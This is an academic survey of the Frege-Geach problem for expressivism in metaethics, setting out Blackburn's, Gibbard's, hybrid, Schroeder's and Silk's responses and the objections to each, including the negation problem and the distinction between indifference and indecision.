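Frege had argued in a similar way that "not" is part of what a speaker asserts, rather than a sign that the speaker is performing a separate act of denying. Someone who says "if the shop is not open, we'll eat at home" uses "not" without denying that the shop is open.

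Hare replied in 1970 that everyone faces this problem. "This is not green" is true in different circumstances from "this is green", yet nobody thinks that "green" has changed its meaning. It contributes the same thing to both sentences, and "not" determines how the meaning of the first depends on the meaning of the second. Hare thought "not" and "if" could operate on acts of commending in the same way. Someone who says "if this is good" doesn't have to commend anything, as long as "this is good" is the right sentence to use for commending.

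Schroeder thinks Hare correctly identified what expressivists need but didn't supply it. Suppose adding "not" to any sentence turned it into a promise to get married before July. "Good" would still make the same contribution everywhere, but we would have no idea why "this is not good" contradicts "this is good".

### What an answer has to deliver

Expressivists therefore have to say which state of mind each complex sentence expresses, and derive that state from the ones people express when they assert the sentence's parts. They also have to explain why a person who accepts the two premises about lying and rejects the conclusion contradicts herself.

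Woods shows why "or" and "if" can't have one meaning in normative sentences and another in descriptive ones. Some sentences mix normative and descriptive claims, such as "lying is wrong or grass is green". "If stealing is fun, it isn't permitted" looks like a moral claim and "if stealing is permitted, it isn't fun" looks like a claim about fun, but the two are equivalent on the usual logic of "if".

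Hare found imperatives encouraging because people put them into longer sentences all the time. "If there's beer in the fridge, get me one" makes sense, and it seems that anyone who understands the command "get me a beer" can understand it. But the comparison with moral language fails in the position Geach asked about, because an imperative can't come straight after "if". "If get me a beer, there's beer in the fridge" makes no sense, whereas "if murder is wrong, it's fun" does, though it would be a strange thing to believe.

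The problem also arises outside logic, with verbs such as "hope" and "wonder". "Max hopes this is good" and "Max wonders whether this is good" work just as they would with "green" in place of "good". Schroeder wrote in 2008 that expressivists had made very little progress with such verbs.

Brandom can more easily explain how "ought" keeps its meaning after "if", because the role of "you ought to leave" in reasoning includes what follows when someone merely supposes it. But he relies on facts about which inferences are good, and Blackburn and Gibbard hoped to explain those facts by the attitudes of the people who make the inferences.

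### Disapproving of a combination of attitudes

Simon Blackburn gave one of the first detailed answers in *Spreading the Word* (1984). He proposed that a conditional expresses an attitude towards other attitudes. Someone who accepts the conditional about lying endorses a certain way of being, on which disapproval of lying brings with it disapproval of getting one's little brother to lie. Schroeder (2011), in *higher-order attitudes, frege's abyss, and the truth in propositions*, finds the idea clearer in a negative form:

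- "Lying is wrong" expresses disapproval of lying.
- "If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong" expresses disapproval of a combination, namely disapproving of lying without disapproving of getting him to lie.

The negative form also explains more. A person who merely cheers for one combination of attitudes can cheer for the opposite one too, so we can't fault her for having it.

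Suppose a girl accepts both premises but doesn't disapprove of getting her little brother to lie. She then disapproves of her own state of mind, which Blackburn called a "fractured sensibility". She can repair it by accepting the conclusion or by giving up one of the premises, the same options logic allows. On this theory, we can also say what it is to accept any conditional, provided we know what it is to accept its two parts.

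Descriptive conditionals are harder for this account to explain. If "if" has the same meaning everywhere, "if it is raining, the streets are wet" must express disapproval of believing that it is raining without believing that the streets are wet. Few people seem to feel such disapproval. Woods adds that people don't always disapprove of inconsistency even in themselves. He regards some inconsistency among his own beliefs as an unwelcome consequence of having so many, and doesn't loathe himself for it.

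The most damaging objection comes from van Roojen's *Expressivism and Irrationality* (1996). Applied to the example about lying, it asks us to consider another argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. It is wrong to disapprove of lying without disapproving of getting your little brother to lie.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

On the negative form of Blackburn's theory, the new second premise expresses the same disapproval as the conditional did. So if the original argument is valid, this one must be too, and it isn't. Suppose an inspector will close any school whose teachers disapprove of lying but not of gossip. A teacher may think it would be wrong to have that combination of attitudes, because her pupils would lose their school. If she also thinks lying is wrong, she has an excellent reason to start disapproving of gossip, but it doesn't follow that gossip is wrong.

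People can disapprove of a state of mind for many reasons that have nothing to do with logic. A teacher who kept tolerating gossip would be like someone who thinks murder is wrong and commits it anyway. Her conduct would clash with her attitudes, but she wouldn't have contradicted herself.

Blackburn could say that conditionals express some attitude other than moral disapproval. Schroeder points out that the same problem would then arise for the new attitude. If we call that attitude shunning, someone could introduce the word "shunnable" for the things we shun. Then "it is shunnable to disapprove of lying without disapproving of gossip" would express the same attitude as "if lying is wrong, gossip is wrong", and the theory would again treat two different claims as one. Schroeder long considered this fatal to every theory of Blackburn's type. He has since argued that a version could survive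 if its defenders adopt minimalism about truth, the view that calling a sentence true adds nothing of substance to asserting it.

### Commitments instead of disapproval

Blackburn revised his theory in *Attitudes and Contents* (1988), starting with "or". Someone who thinks that lying is wrong or stealing is wrong needn't disapprove of either, but she is committed to disapproving of one if she comes to tolerate the other. "If" needs no separate treatment, because in elementary logic "if P, then Q" is equivalent to "not P, or Q". The girl who accepts the conditional about her brother is therefore committed to either tolerating lying or disapproving of getting him to lie. Once she disapproves of lying, she can keep that commitment only by disapproving of getting him to lie.

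This handles mixed sentences well. A pupil who thinks that either lying is wrong or his teacher is too strict is committed to disapproving of lying if he doesn't believe that his teacher is too strict. This commitment doesn't require him to have any feelings about his beliefs.

Woods thinks the revision also answers van Roojen, because it no longer explains "if" by disapproval of one's own attitudes. Schroeder says Blackburn's later paper doesn't address the heart of the objection. Who is right depends on what a commitment is. If the girl's commitment is a further attitude towards her attitudes, someone could introduce a word for expressing it, and van Roojen's objection would apply again. If it is only a matter of which attitudes she can coherently have together, the objection fails, but Blackburn then has to explain coherence. Two beliefs clash when they can't both be true. It is less obvious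 why tolerating and disapproving of the same thing should clash, and Schroeder accuses Blackburn of assuming that they do.

Woods also objects to rewriting sentences with only "or" and "not". Logicians can do this for every sentence of elementary logic, but English has a much richer vocabulary. Expressivists set out to explain how people actually talk, and a theory that starts with such a translation seems to explain a different language.

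### Pairs of worlds and plans

Gibbard borrowed his solution from linguistics. Linguists often represent the meaning of a descriptive sentence as a set of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. "It is raining" corresponds to the worlds in which it is raining, and anyone who comes to believe it rules out the others. Gibbard pairs worlds with hyperplans, his term for complete plans for living, and represents the meaning of a sentence as a set of these pairs.

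A small example has two worlds, one rainy and one dry, and one decision, whether to take an umbrella. In this example, "ought" depends on the actual weather, whether or not anyone knows it. A hyperplan settles whether to take the umbrella in rain and whether to take it in dry weather, so there are four hyperplans and eight pairs of a world and a hyperplan.

| World | Plan for rain | Plan for dry weather | "I ought to take the umbrella" | "If I ought to take the umbrella, it is raining" |
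|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Take it | Take it | Keeps | Keeps |
| Rain | Take it | Leave it | Keeps | Keeps |
| Rain | Leave it | Take it | Rules out | Keeps |
| Rain | Leave it | Leave it | Rules out | Keeps |
| Dry | Take it | Take it | Keeps | Rules out |
| Dry | Take it | Leave it | Rules out | Keeps |
| Dry | Leave it | Take it | Keeps | Rules out |
| Dry | Leave it | Leave it | Rules out | Keeps |

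"I ought to take the umbrella" keeps the four pairs in which the plan for that world's weather is to take it. Gibbard's rule for "if P, then Q" is to keep every pair that P rules out and every pair that Q keeps. In "If I ought to take the umbrella, then it is raining", P rules out four pairs and Q keeps four. Two pairs are in both groups, so the conditional keeps six. It rules out the two in which the weather is dry and the plan for dry weather is to take the umbrella.

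*The problem with the Frege–Geach problem* (Charlow 2013) gives the definitions of inconsistency and validity that go with this model. Sentences are inconsistent if no pair belongs to all of them. An argument is valid if every pair that belongs to all its premises also belongs to its conclusion. Only the top two pairs in the table belong to both "I ought to take the umbrella" and the conditional. It is raining in both pairs, so "it is raining" follows. These are the standard definitions from possible-worlds semantics, with pairs in place of worlds.

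The example leaves out plans that permit either option. Adding them gives three possibilities for each kind of weather, so there are nine hyperplans and eighteen pairs. The first premise then keeps six pairs and the second keeps fifteen. Three pairs remain under both premises, and it is raining in all three.

This meets Geach's demand, because "I ought to take the umbrella" corresponds to the same four pairs whether it stands alone or comes after "if". A speaker who asserts it alone rules out the other four, and so expresses a plan. A speaker who puts it after "if" uses those four pairs to specify a combination of plan and weather that she rules out. Mixed sentences need no special rule, and we can swap and negate the two halves of a conditional without changing which pairs it keeps. For example, "If it isn't raining, it's not the case that I ought to take the umbrella" keeps the same six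 pairs as the original.

Van Roojen directed his objection at both Gibbard and Blackburn, but Gibbard has a better reply than Blackburn. For Gibbard, ruling out a combination of plan and belief means disagreeing with anyone who has it, which is different from wanting not to have it oneself. The teacher wants to avoid tolerating gossip while the inspector is around, but she can still agree with someone who tolerates it.

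It is harder to say which states of mind these sets represent. Nobody has a plan for every situation, so Gibbard represents an undecided person by all the hyperplans she hasn't ruled out, just as linguists represent an uninformed person by many worlds. But someone might accept only the conditional, with no plan to take the umbrella or to leave it, and no opinion about the weather. We know only that her state of mind clashes with planning to take the umbrella while believing that it is dry.

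Expressivists need a state of mind for each sentence, but Woods points out that they needn't find a sentence for each of the 256 sets that the eight pairs form. Charlow stresses that for Gibbard the sets only represent states of mind, and that the explanation has to come from the states themselves. If we can describe a state only by what it clashes with, the table lets us predict which arguments are valid but doesn't explain why they are.

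### From a plan to the weather

Cian Dorr raised a different problem in 2002, about when it is reasonable to draw such conclusions. Suppose Nora works in a basement and has no idea what the weather is like. She accepts that if she ought to take the umbrella, it is raining, which leaves her with four rainy pairs and two dry ones. Then she comes to think that she ought to take the umbrella. Only two rainy pairs are left, so she concludes that it is raining. If, as Gibbard holds, only her plan changed, she seems to have discovered what the weather is like by deciding what to carry.

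In Dorr's example, a man called Edgar accepts that if lying is wrong, the souls of liars will suffer in the afterlife. He later becomes convinced that lying is wrong and concludes that they will suffer. This seems reasonable. But if his moral conviction is like a desire, then a desire-like attitude has led him to a belief about the afterlife. Schroeder (2009), in *How Not to Avoid Wishful Thinking*, presents this as a dilemma: expressivists must either call a reasonable inference unreasonable or accept that wishful thinking is sometimes rational.

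Gibbard's definition of validity can't settle the matter, because someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument has to either accept the conclusion or give up a premise, and often she should give up a premise. Dorr's problem also doesn't arise for every kind of expressivism. Some philosophers think that "it will probably rain" expresses a degree of confidence rather than describing a probability. They have to explain what "probably" means after "if", but basing a belief on how confident one is of something else isn't wishful thinking.

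James Lenman replied that Nora must have had grounds for thinking that she ought to take the umbrella. Perhaps her colleagues came back from lunch in wet coats. She could then have inferred from the coats that it was raining, without first concluding that she ought to take the umbrella. This reply is convincing about umbrellas, because almost any reason to take one is also evidence of rain.

It is less convincing about morality. Lenman imagines someone who thinks an act is wrong exactly when it breaks one of the Ten Commandments, and that Derek never breaks any of them. If she infers from the wrongness of lustful looks that Derek never looks at women that way, she could have reached the same conclusion from her beliefs about Derek and the Commandments alone. Schroeder objects that few people have a general principle about exactly which acts are wrong. Edgar may have become convinced that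 lying is wrong by thinking about how it feels to be deceived, but how that feels is no evidence about the afterlife.

David Enoch looks for the evidence in Nora's own judgment. If it has always been raining when she ought to have taken an umbrella, it has presumably also been raining when she thought she ought to, so her thinking so is a sign of rain, as an aching knee might be. Schroeder replies that by this reasoning everyone would have evidence that all and only the things they disapprove of are wrong, which is absurdly arrogant. People can also be mistaken about what they disapprove of. For example, a man's therapist might wrongly convince him that he disapproves of pornography. His evidence about which acts he disapproves of would then differ from his evidence about which acts are wrong.

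Schroeder thinks a more promising reply is to accept that an attitude can support a belief but deny that this has to be wishful thinking. A wishful thinker believes something because she wants it to be true, and Nora needn't want it to rain. She also relies on the conditional, which she may have had good reason to accept. But if she decided on a whim to take the umbrella, she ought to give up the conditional rather than conclude that it is raining. The reply therefore works only if some plans are justified and others are not, in a way that bears on what to believe. Expressivists have yet to explain what it is to have evidence for a plan.

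### Letting a belief carry the logic

Ridge noticed that Dorr's problem doesn't arise if every ought-judgment includes an ordinary belief. Suppose Nora's judgment combines a plan to stay dry with the belief that she will get wet without her umbrella. She can then infer from that belief that it is raining, without wishful thinking.

Theories of this kind, known as hybrid expressivism, also have a simple answer to Geach. On one version, "lying is wrong" expresses the belief that lying has a certain property, G, and disapproval of whatever has G. "If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong" expresses the belief that if lying has G, so does getting him to lie, along with the same disapproval. The argument is valid because the belief in the conclusion follows from the beliefs in the premises. All three sentences express the same disapproval, so the conclusion adds no new attitude.

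But it is hard to say what G is. A lawyer may disapprove of acts because they violate people's rights, and a utilitarian because they fail to produce the most happiness. If G differs between them, the lawyer won't know what belief the utilitarian is expressing unless she already knows his moral views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embedding Problem Response Strategies* adds that if a speaker's attitudes change halfway through an argument, "wrong" will stand for one property in one premise and another in the next, which is the equivocation Geach complained about. If G is the same for everyone, the lawyer and the utilitarian must both ascribe it to the acts they call wrong, and no obvious property fits.

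Daniel Boisvert, who thinks that G is the same for everyone, models moral words on slurs. A slur combines a fixed description with a fixed attitude, and it can appear in any sentence where an ordinary descriptive word can. But people who use a slur to report what someone else thinks usually express their own contempt, whereas a speaker who says "Sarah thinks that cursing is wrong" doesn't express disapproval of cursing.

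Bex-Priestley and Gamester argue in *Sidestepping the Frege–Geach Problem* (2023) that the belief contained in a moral judgment can't explain the judgment's logic. Hybrid expressivists accept that the belief can be true when the judgment isn't, and vice versa. For example, the lawyer can agree with the utilitarian that a certain lie failed to produce the most happiness and still deny that it was wrong. But then two moral judgments might both be true even though the beliefs they contain can't be. So the inconsistency of the beliefs doesn't explain why the judgments are inconsistent.

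Bex-Priestley and Gamester think expressivists should explain what it is to think that two moral sentences are inconsistent, rather than what makes them inconsistent. Gibbard treats "means" in a similar way.

Woods has a more general worry about hybrid theories. Once a belief explains all the logical relations between moral claims, a cognitivist can say that those claims express the belief and merely suggest an attitude. It is then unclear what the hybrid theory adds.

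### Leaving long sentences to ordinary semantics

Metasemantic expressivists use attitudes only to explain why an ordinary semantic theory is true of the language people speak. Ridge does this by combining his hybrid account of judgment with a standard theory of truth conditions. Charlow and Yalcin give normative sentences a different kind of meaning, but they also leave "if" and "not" to ordinary semantics.

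Yalcin (2016), in *Expressivism by force*, thinks expressivists are wrong to look for the structure of language by building speech acts, or the attitudes behind them, out of smaller ones. People commend, warn and promise by uttering whole sentences, and it makes little sense to ask which of these acts a single word performs inside a sentence. He instead treats sentences as true or false relative to a world and a hyperplan, so "I ought to take the umbrella" is true or false only relative to a plan. He compares this to the logician's formula "x is tall", which is true or false only once we have chosen something for "x" to stand for. Such formulas combine with "if" and "not" without difficulty, and no one thinks they raise a Frege-Geach problem.

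In Yalcin's view, this is expressivist because of how such sentences affect a conversation. Following Robert Stalnaker, he thinks of the people in a conversation as keeping track of the possibilities they haven't yet ruled out. When someone says "it is raining", the participants rule out the worlds where it isn't. When someone says "I ought to take the umbrella", they rule out pairs partly because of the plans in them. On this view, expressivism is about how speakers use normative sentences, and it is compatible with more than one theory of how those sentences are built.

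Charlow thinks a semantic theory shouldn't use states of mind as meanings, because people can be inconsistent. There is no possible world in which it is both true and false that it is raining. But a man can irrationally be set on taking his umbrella while also regarding leaving it at home as permitted. If the meanings of "required" and "permitted" were sets of states of mind, his could fit both "taking it is required" and "leaving it is permitted".

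For Charlow, the meaning of a sentence is therefore a set of strategies. Strategies are abstract objects, and "required" and "permitted" are related in them as "necessary" and "possible" are. No strategy both requires taking the umbrella and permits leaving it, just as nothing is both necessarily true and possibly false. Charlow uses states of mind only to explain why a sentence has a set of strategies as its meaning. It has that meaning because people use the sentence to guide their plans.

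Woods doubts that this solves the problem, because someone still has to say what the formal objects represent. Yalcin admits that "hyperplan" can look like a name for something unexplained. Gibbard introduces the term by imagining a person who has decided what to do in every situation, but deciding what to do was what he wanted to explain. Yalcin prefers to build hyperplans out of possible worlds. He treats an option as the set of worlds in which someone takes it, and a hyperplan as a function that selects some options from any set of options. This explains what a hyperplan is, but not what makes it true that Nora has ruled some hyperplans out. Yalcin expects the answer to come from the role her state of mind plays in what she does.

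### The same table for a realist

Because the formal objects are hard to interpret, it is also unclear what their success can prove. James Dreier observed in 1999 that a moral realist could use Gibbard's model. A realist might think that what people ought to do depends on ordinary facts, such as the weather, but not be sure how. The two worlds in the table still represent the possible weather, but the four hyperplans now represent four hypotheses about what people ought to do in each kind of weather. When she comes to believe that she ought to take the umbrella, she rules out the same four pairs as Nora, and the argument about rain is valid for the same reason.

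The model therefore doesn't favour expressivism over realism. It shows that if ruling out a plan is a practical state, such states can have the logic we expect of "ought". Gibbard needs other arguments, such as those from the open question and from motivation, to show that it is a practical state. The problem of wishful thinking doesn't arise for the realist, because on her view anyone who concludes that it is raining has inferred this from two beliefs.

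## Which attitude does "not wrong" express?

In Gibbard's table of worlds and plans, a negated sentence allows the pairs that the original rules out. Every plan in the table is either to take the umbrella or to leave it, so "it's not the case that I ought to take the umbrella" allows the same pairs as "I ought to leave the umbrella". But someone who thinks it doesn't matter whether she takes it would accept the first sentence and deny the second. Adding plans that permit either option separates the two, but expressivists still have to say what state of mind a person is in when she thinks that something isn't wrong, or isn't required.

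The philosopher Nicholas Unwin showed in 1999 why this question is hard for expressivists. "Jane thinks murder is wrong" has three places for "not", but "Jane disapproves of murder" has only two.

| What Jane thinks | The same thing in terms of disapproval |
|---|---|
| Jane thinks murder is wrong | Jane disapproves of murder |
| Jane does not think murder is wrong | Jane does not disapprove of murder |
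| Jane thinks murder is not wrong | ? |
| Jane thinks not murdering is wrong | Jane disapproves of not murdering |

If Jane has never thought about murder, she doesn't think it is wrong, but she doesn't think it is permissible either. If she thinks not murdering is wrong, she thinks people have a duty to murder. Thinking that murder is not wrong is a third attitude, and expressivists can't describe it by adding "not" to "Jane disapproves of murder". In "Jane thinks murder is wrong", "not" can go between "thinks" and "wrong", but "disapproves" replaces both words and leaves nowhere to put it.

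Schroeder (2008), in *How Expressivists Can and Should Solve Their Problem with Negation*, proves that "not wrong" can't express disapproval of something else. Suppose "whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of X. To explain why this contradicts "whistling is wrong", X must be incompatible with whistling. By the same reasoning, "not whistling is not wrong" expresses disapproval of some Y that is incompatible with not whistling. Then anyone who does X isn't whistling and anyone who does Y is, so X and Y are incompatible too. "Whistling is not wrong" would therefore contradict "not whistling is not wrong". But most people accept both, because they think whistling is optional.

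### Calling it tolerance

Blackburn and other expressivists say that "murder is not wrong" expresses a different attitude from disapproval, usually tolerance of murder, and that nobody can consistently tolerate and disapprove of the same thing. This is false in the everyday sense of "tolerate", since a mother can tolerate her son's smoking and disapprove of it. So "tolerance" has to be a technical term for a state that is inconsistent with disapproval, and expressivists haven't yet explained what makes any state inconsistent with it.

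Schroeder compares them to a woman who believes in two unrelated properties, permissibility and impermissibility. By "not permissible" she just means "impermissible", and she assumes that nothing can have both properties. Her sentences then contradict each other when they should, but only because of that assumption, not because of what "not" means.

He distinguishes two ways in which attitudes can be inconsistent:

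- **A-type inconsistency** is holding one kind of attitude towards inconsistent contents, such as believing that it is raining and believing that it isn't.
- **B-type inconsistency** is holding two different kinds of attitude towards the same content, such as disapproving of murder and tolerating it.

Not every attitude can give rise to A-type inconsistency. For example, someone can consistently wonder whether it is raining and wonder whether it isn't. Schroeder calls belief and intention "inconsistency-transmitting", because it is inconsistent to believe or intend inconsistent things. He thinks expressivists may assume that disapproval is like intention in this respect. (Even this assumption is risky, because if the demand for consistent intentions derives from the norms for belief, intention is no model for disapproval.) But he doesn't think they may assume that tolerating something is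 inconsistent with disapproving of it, since there are few good examples of B-type inconsistency elsewhere.

They would also have to assume it repeatedly. Someone who thinks that murder is wrong and stealing is wrong does more than disapprove of doing both. She also does more than disapprove of each separately, because people don't always combine the things they think. For example, an author can believe each sentence in her book without believing that they are all true. So "and" seems to require a new attitude, the negation of the whole sentence requires another, and so on without end. Terry Horgan and Mark Timmons accepted this in 2006, holding that each use of a word like "not" or "and" produces a new kind of attitude, which they defined by its logical relations to simpler ones. In Schroeder's view, they had listed what expressivists need to explain without explaining it.

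Another proposal is that thinking an act isn't wrong means being against disapproval of it. Ralph Wedgwood, who isn't an expressivist, proposed a theory of this kind on expressivists' behalf. In *Getting Noncognitivism out of the Woods*, a reply to Wedgwood and another critic, Schroeder objects that it has the fault van Roojen found in Blackburn's account of "if". "Whistling isn't wrong" would express the same attitude as "it is wrong to disapprove of whistling", but someone may think that neither whistling nor disapproving of it is wrong. The proposal also fails for other attitudes, since someone who wonders whether whistling isn't wrong is not against wondering whether it is.

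### Being for blaming

Schroeder's own solution starts from ordinary descriptive language. When Jane thinks grass is not green, her thought has two parts, a general attitude of belief and the property of being green, and "not" can go between them. If "grass is green" instead expressed a single, unanalysable attitude towards grass, which we could call believing-green, there would be nowhere to put the "not" in "Jane thinks grass is not green".

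He therefore divides disapproval in two as well. The general attitude is "being for", a positive attitude towards doing something. Other things being equal, people who are for doing something tend to do it. Disapproving of murder is being for blaming people for murder.

| What Jane thinks | Schroeder's analysis |
|---|---|
| Jane thinks murder is wrong | Jane is for blaming for murder |
| Jane does not think murder is wrong | Jane is not for blaming for murder |
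| Jane thinks murder is not wrong | Jane is for not blaming for murder |
| Jane thinks not murdering is wrong | Jane is for blaming for not murdering |

On Schroeder's account, to disapprove of an action is to be for blaming people for it, and to tolerate it is to be for not blaming them. The two attitudes clash because nobody can both blame and not blame someone for the same thing. The inconsistency is therefore A-type, since it involves a single attitude toward incompatible contents, although it had looked B-type. Blame isn't essential to this solution, and Schroeder says that "avoiding" would have worked as well.

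"And" and "or" go in the same place as "not", which gives an explanation of Geach's argument about lying. If we read "if P, then Q" as "not P, or Q", a person who accepts both premises and denies the conclusion has three attitudes:

1. She is for blaming for lying.
2. She is for either not blaming for lying or blaming for getting your little brother to lie.
3. She is for not blaming for getting your little brother to lie.

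Nobody could do all of these things, and ordinary logic is enough to show it. So if being for is inconsistency-transmitting, she is inconsistent.

Much depends on that assumption. Sinclair (2011), in *Moral Expressivism and Sentential Negation*, notes that expressivists still have to explain why being for transmits inconsistency, and that people often wish for incompatible things. A father may feel drawn both to blaming his son for a lie and to letting it go, without contradicting himself. Being for must therefore be more like intending than feeling drawn. Schroeder hopes that whatever explains why beliefs and intentions transmit inconsistency will also explain why being for does, but he doesn't say what the explanation is.

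### What becomes of belief

People also combine normative and descriptive claims in one sentence. "Murder is wrong and grass is green" contradicts both "murder is not wrong" and "grass is not green". If all inconsistency between attitudes is A-type, all three sentences must express the same kind of attitude. Baker and Woods give another example in *How Expressivists Can and Should Explain Inconsistency*. "Jack is not poor" seems to express a plain belief, yet it contradicts "everyone is either wicked or poor, but Jack is not wicked".

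Schroeder draws the conclusion in his book *Being For* (2008), where he analyses belief itself as a kind of being for. To believe that grass is green is to be for proceeding as if grass is green. This is a surprising result for expressivists, who need to rethink their argument from motivation if beliefs are practical attitudes too.

Descriptive sentences now have one place too many for "not". A juror who hasn't made up her mind may be for not proceeding as if the defendant is guilty. That isn't the same as being for proceeding as if he is not guilty, and only the second attitude amounts to believing him innocent. Schroeder needs a rule for "not" that puts it in the right place for guilt without putting it in the wrong place for wrongness. His solution is to pair each attitude with a weaker one that it entails:

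| Sentence | Stronger attitude: being for ... | Weaker attitude: being for ... |
|---|---|---|
| He is guilty | proceeding as if he is guilty | not proceeding as if he is not guilty |
| He is not guilty | proceeding as if he is not guilty | not proceeding as if he is guilty |
| Murder is wrong | blaming for murder | blaming for murder |
| Murder is not wrong | not blaming for murder | not blaming for murder |

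To negate a sentence, we put "not" in front of what each attitude is for, cancel any double negatives, and swap the two attitudes. The rule works for both descriptive and normative sentences, but only because Schroeder makes the two attitudes identical when the sentence is normative.

This causes trouble with "might". Schroeder suggests, plausibly, that "he might be guilty" expresses only the weaker attitude in the pair, being for not proceeding as if he is not guilty. But the weaker attitude for "murder is wrong" is the same as the stronger one, so "murder might be wrong" would mean the same as "murder is wrong". Someone who can't decide whether eating meat is wrong, and so says that it might be, would be condemning it. Schroeder noticed this and concluded that either his account of "might" or his treatment of normative sentences had to change.

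Suspending judgment raises a similar problem. The juror can be for not proceeding as if the defendant is guilty and also for not proceeding as if he is innocent. But the corresponding attitudes about meat, being for not blaming people who eat it and being for blaming them, are inconsistent. She can suspend judgment about meat only by having no attitude.

Wedgwood and Brandom both asked why anyone would have the weaker attitude as well, when the stronger one guarantees it. In his reply to Wedgwood, Schroeder admits he has no very good answer. His best suggestion is that people have only the stronger attitude, and that the theorist lists the weaker one to keep track of what the negated sentence expresses. He can extend the theory to "all" and "some", but it has difficulty with "most" and "many". His paper on negation also leaves tense for later. It isn't obvious, for example, what a person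 is for when she says it used to be wrong to enter the wood, while the herons were nesting, but isn't now.

Schroeder built the best version of expressivism he could to find out what it would commit expressivists to, not to rescue the view. He thinks expressivists should adopt his account of negation, but adds, "I don't think that it is true", and he finds expressivism less plausible the more he learns about its commitments. *Being For* concedes that many readers will take its account of belief as a refutation of expressivism. *Expression and Guidance* compares solving such problems to pushing down a bump in a rug, because another problem then appears elsewhere, most likely in the expressivist's moral psychology.

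### Approval whatever you want

Another reply keeps A-type inconsistency but finds the missing place for "not" elsewhere. Schwartz and Hom (2014), in *Why the Negation Problem Is Not a Problem for Expressivism*, object that Schroeder puts an activity, such as blaming, between the attitude and the act being judged. They think this makes it harder to explain why people who judge an act required are moved to do it. They instead place the extra structure in words like "required" and "permitted", which on their view contain a hidden "all" or "some".

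The same structure occurs in words that have nothing to do with morality. A misanthrope is someone who hates all people. If Sally isn't a misanthrope, she may hate only some people or she may like everyone, because "not" applies to the hidden "all". Schwartz and Hom hold that a moral requirement applies to people whatever they happen to want, an idea they trace to Kant. They analyse Sally's judgments about George as follows:

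- Giving is required: Sally approves of George's giving whatever he wants.
- Giving is not required: Sally approves of his not giving if he has certain desires.
- Not giving is required: Sally approves of his not giving whatever he wants.

Permission is then approval that depends on what the person wants. If Sally thinks that George may wear high heels, she approves of his wearing them if he wants to and of his not wearing them if he doesn't. This describes tolerance more naturally than "being for not blaming" does, and it requires no new attitude.

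The analysis of "required" is doubtful, though. We may admire a soldier for throwing herself on a grenade, and approve of her doing so regardless of what she wanted, without thinking that she had to do it. Schwartz and Hom recognise this difficulty and suggest that such acts may be required in a broad sense.

Their explanation also depends on the assumption that it is inconsistent to approve of incompatible things, as Schroeder assumed it is to be for them. Without that assumption, approving of George's giving whatever he wants would not clash with approving of his not giving in some cases. A critic can also ask what happens when we negate approval itself. Schwartz and Hom answer that at least one normative word, "good" when we use it to recommend a choice, has no middle position. Suppose a basketball team asks an adviser whether to draft Magic Johnson or Larry Bird. If she says that neither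 is better, the team still doesn't know what to do, so Schwartz and Hom count her as not having recommended either. But the shopper with two identical tins definitely thinks that neither is better, which differs from never having compared them. Counting both as an absence of recommendation threatens to lose the distinction Unwin asked for.

### Indifference and indecision

Someone who thinks an act is optional has made up their mind about it. A shopper who is indifferent between two tins has settled that it doesn't matter which she takes, while an undecided shopper hasn't settled anything. A realist can draw this distinction by saying that the indifferent shopper believes the tins are equally good, but expressivists need another way to draw it.

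In 2006, James Dreier proposed a way to distinguish indifference from indecision using only preference. A person is indifferent between two options if she prefers neither to the other, prefers the same things to both, and prefers both to the same things. If she prefers neither but fails one of the other conditions, she is undecided. Suppose a girl has no preference between ten jellybeans and a doughnut, or between eleven jellybeans and the doughnut, but prefers eleven jellybeans to ten. She is undecided between ten jellybeans and the doughnut, because she prefers eleven jellybeans to the ten but not to the doughnut.

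*How to Be an Ethical Expressivist* (Silk 2015) gives two examples that this definition doesn't handle well. In the first, Chip would rather eat either vanilla or chocolate ice cream than be stabbed, and he would rather win the lottery than eat either. He has no other relevant preferences and has never compared the flavours. By Dreier's definition he is indifferent between them, but in fact he is undecided. Dreier can answer that most people have enough preferences to avoid this result. In the second example, a parent can save only one of two children. The parent doesn't prefer saving one over the other, and the offer of a free box of tissues with one of them wouldn't settle the matter. Dreier would call this indecision, yet the parent may have thought the question through and concluded that the two children's lives can't be ranked.

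Dreier used his distinction to repair Gibbard's theory by letting people with complete plans be indifferent, though Silk thinks Gibbard already allowed this. Schroeder replies that the repair doesn't remove the need for B-type inconsistency. Someone who thinks murder is wrong must disagree with a planner who is indifferent to it, and we still need to know why these two attitudes conflict.

Silk finds an answer in the logic of preference. Circular preferences among tea, coffee and cocoa are incoherent, but they aren't a case of one attitude towards contradictory contents, or of two kinds of attitude towards the same content. What makes them incoherent is that they don't fit into a single ranking. In Silk's theory, which he calls ordering expressivism, normative judgments express such rankings. The basic attitude is weak preference, or preferring one thing at least as much as another. Jane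 ranks the ways things could go:

- To require giving to charity is to have giving in all of one's top-ranked possibilities.
- To permit not giving is to have not giving in at least one of them.

No ranking can both require giving and permit not giving, so "giving is required" contradicts "giving is not required". An undecided person has several rankings, one for each way she could coherently settle her preferences. Jane thinks giving is not required if every one of her rankings permits not giving. If only some of them do, she thinks neither that giving is required nor that it isn't. The account can therefore distinguish thinking that giving is not required from merely not thinking that it is required, which expressivists had trouble doing.

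Silk connects these rankings to how people choose. An undecided person tends to put off choosing, while someone who is indifferent treats the options alike whenever either is available. The parent doesn't put off the choice, but doesn't treat the children alike either, since the parent ranks saving one child and getting the tissues above saving that child without them, but not above saving the other child.

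The theory also avoids Schroeder's account of belief. Silk uses pairs of a world and a ranking, much as Gibbard used pairs of a world and a hyperplan. A mixed sentence can then rule out some of these pairs without treating the belief that grass is green as a practical attitude. Silk can also use what linguists already know about "must" and "may", which they commonly explain by ranking possibilities.

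Silk acknowledges that he leaves it to decision theorists to explain why preferences have to fit into a ranking. Appealing to preference also brings back the problem of the man who thinks he ought to pack but would rather not. Silk offers preference only as an example and says that another practical attitude would work if it had the right logic. But the attitudes that seemed closest to "ought", such as ruling out a preference, were harder to explain than preference is.

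### Ordinary clashes between attitudes

Baker and Woods question Schroeder's demand that expressivists do without B-type inconsistency. They define it more broadly than he does, as any clash between attitudes that doesn't come from holding the same kind of attitude towards inconsistent contents, and they think it is widespread. For example, someone who believes that the shop is open can't coherently wonder whether it is. Schroeder himself mentions believing something while doubting it, and intending to do something while believing that one won't, but he suspects that these clashes reduce to A-type inconsistency.

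They also deny that A-type inconsistency is better understood. Two beliefs can have contradictory contents, but so can two wonderings. Something about belief must explain why contradictory contents matter for beliefs, and nobody has an uncontroversial account of what it is.

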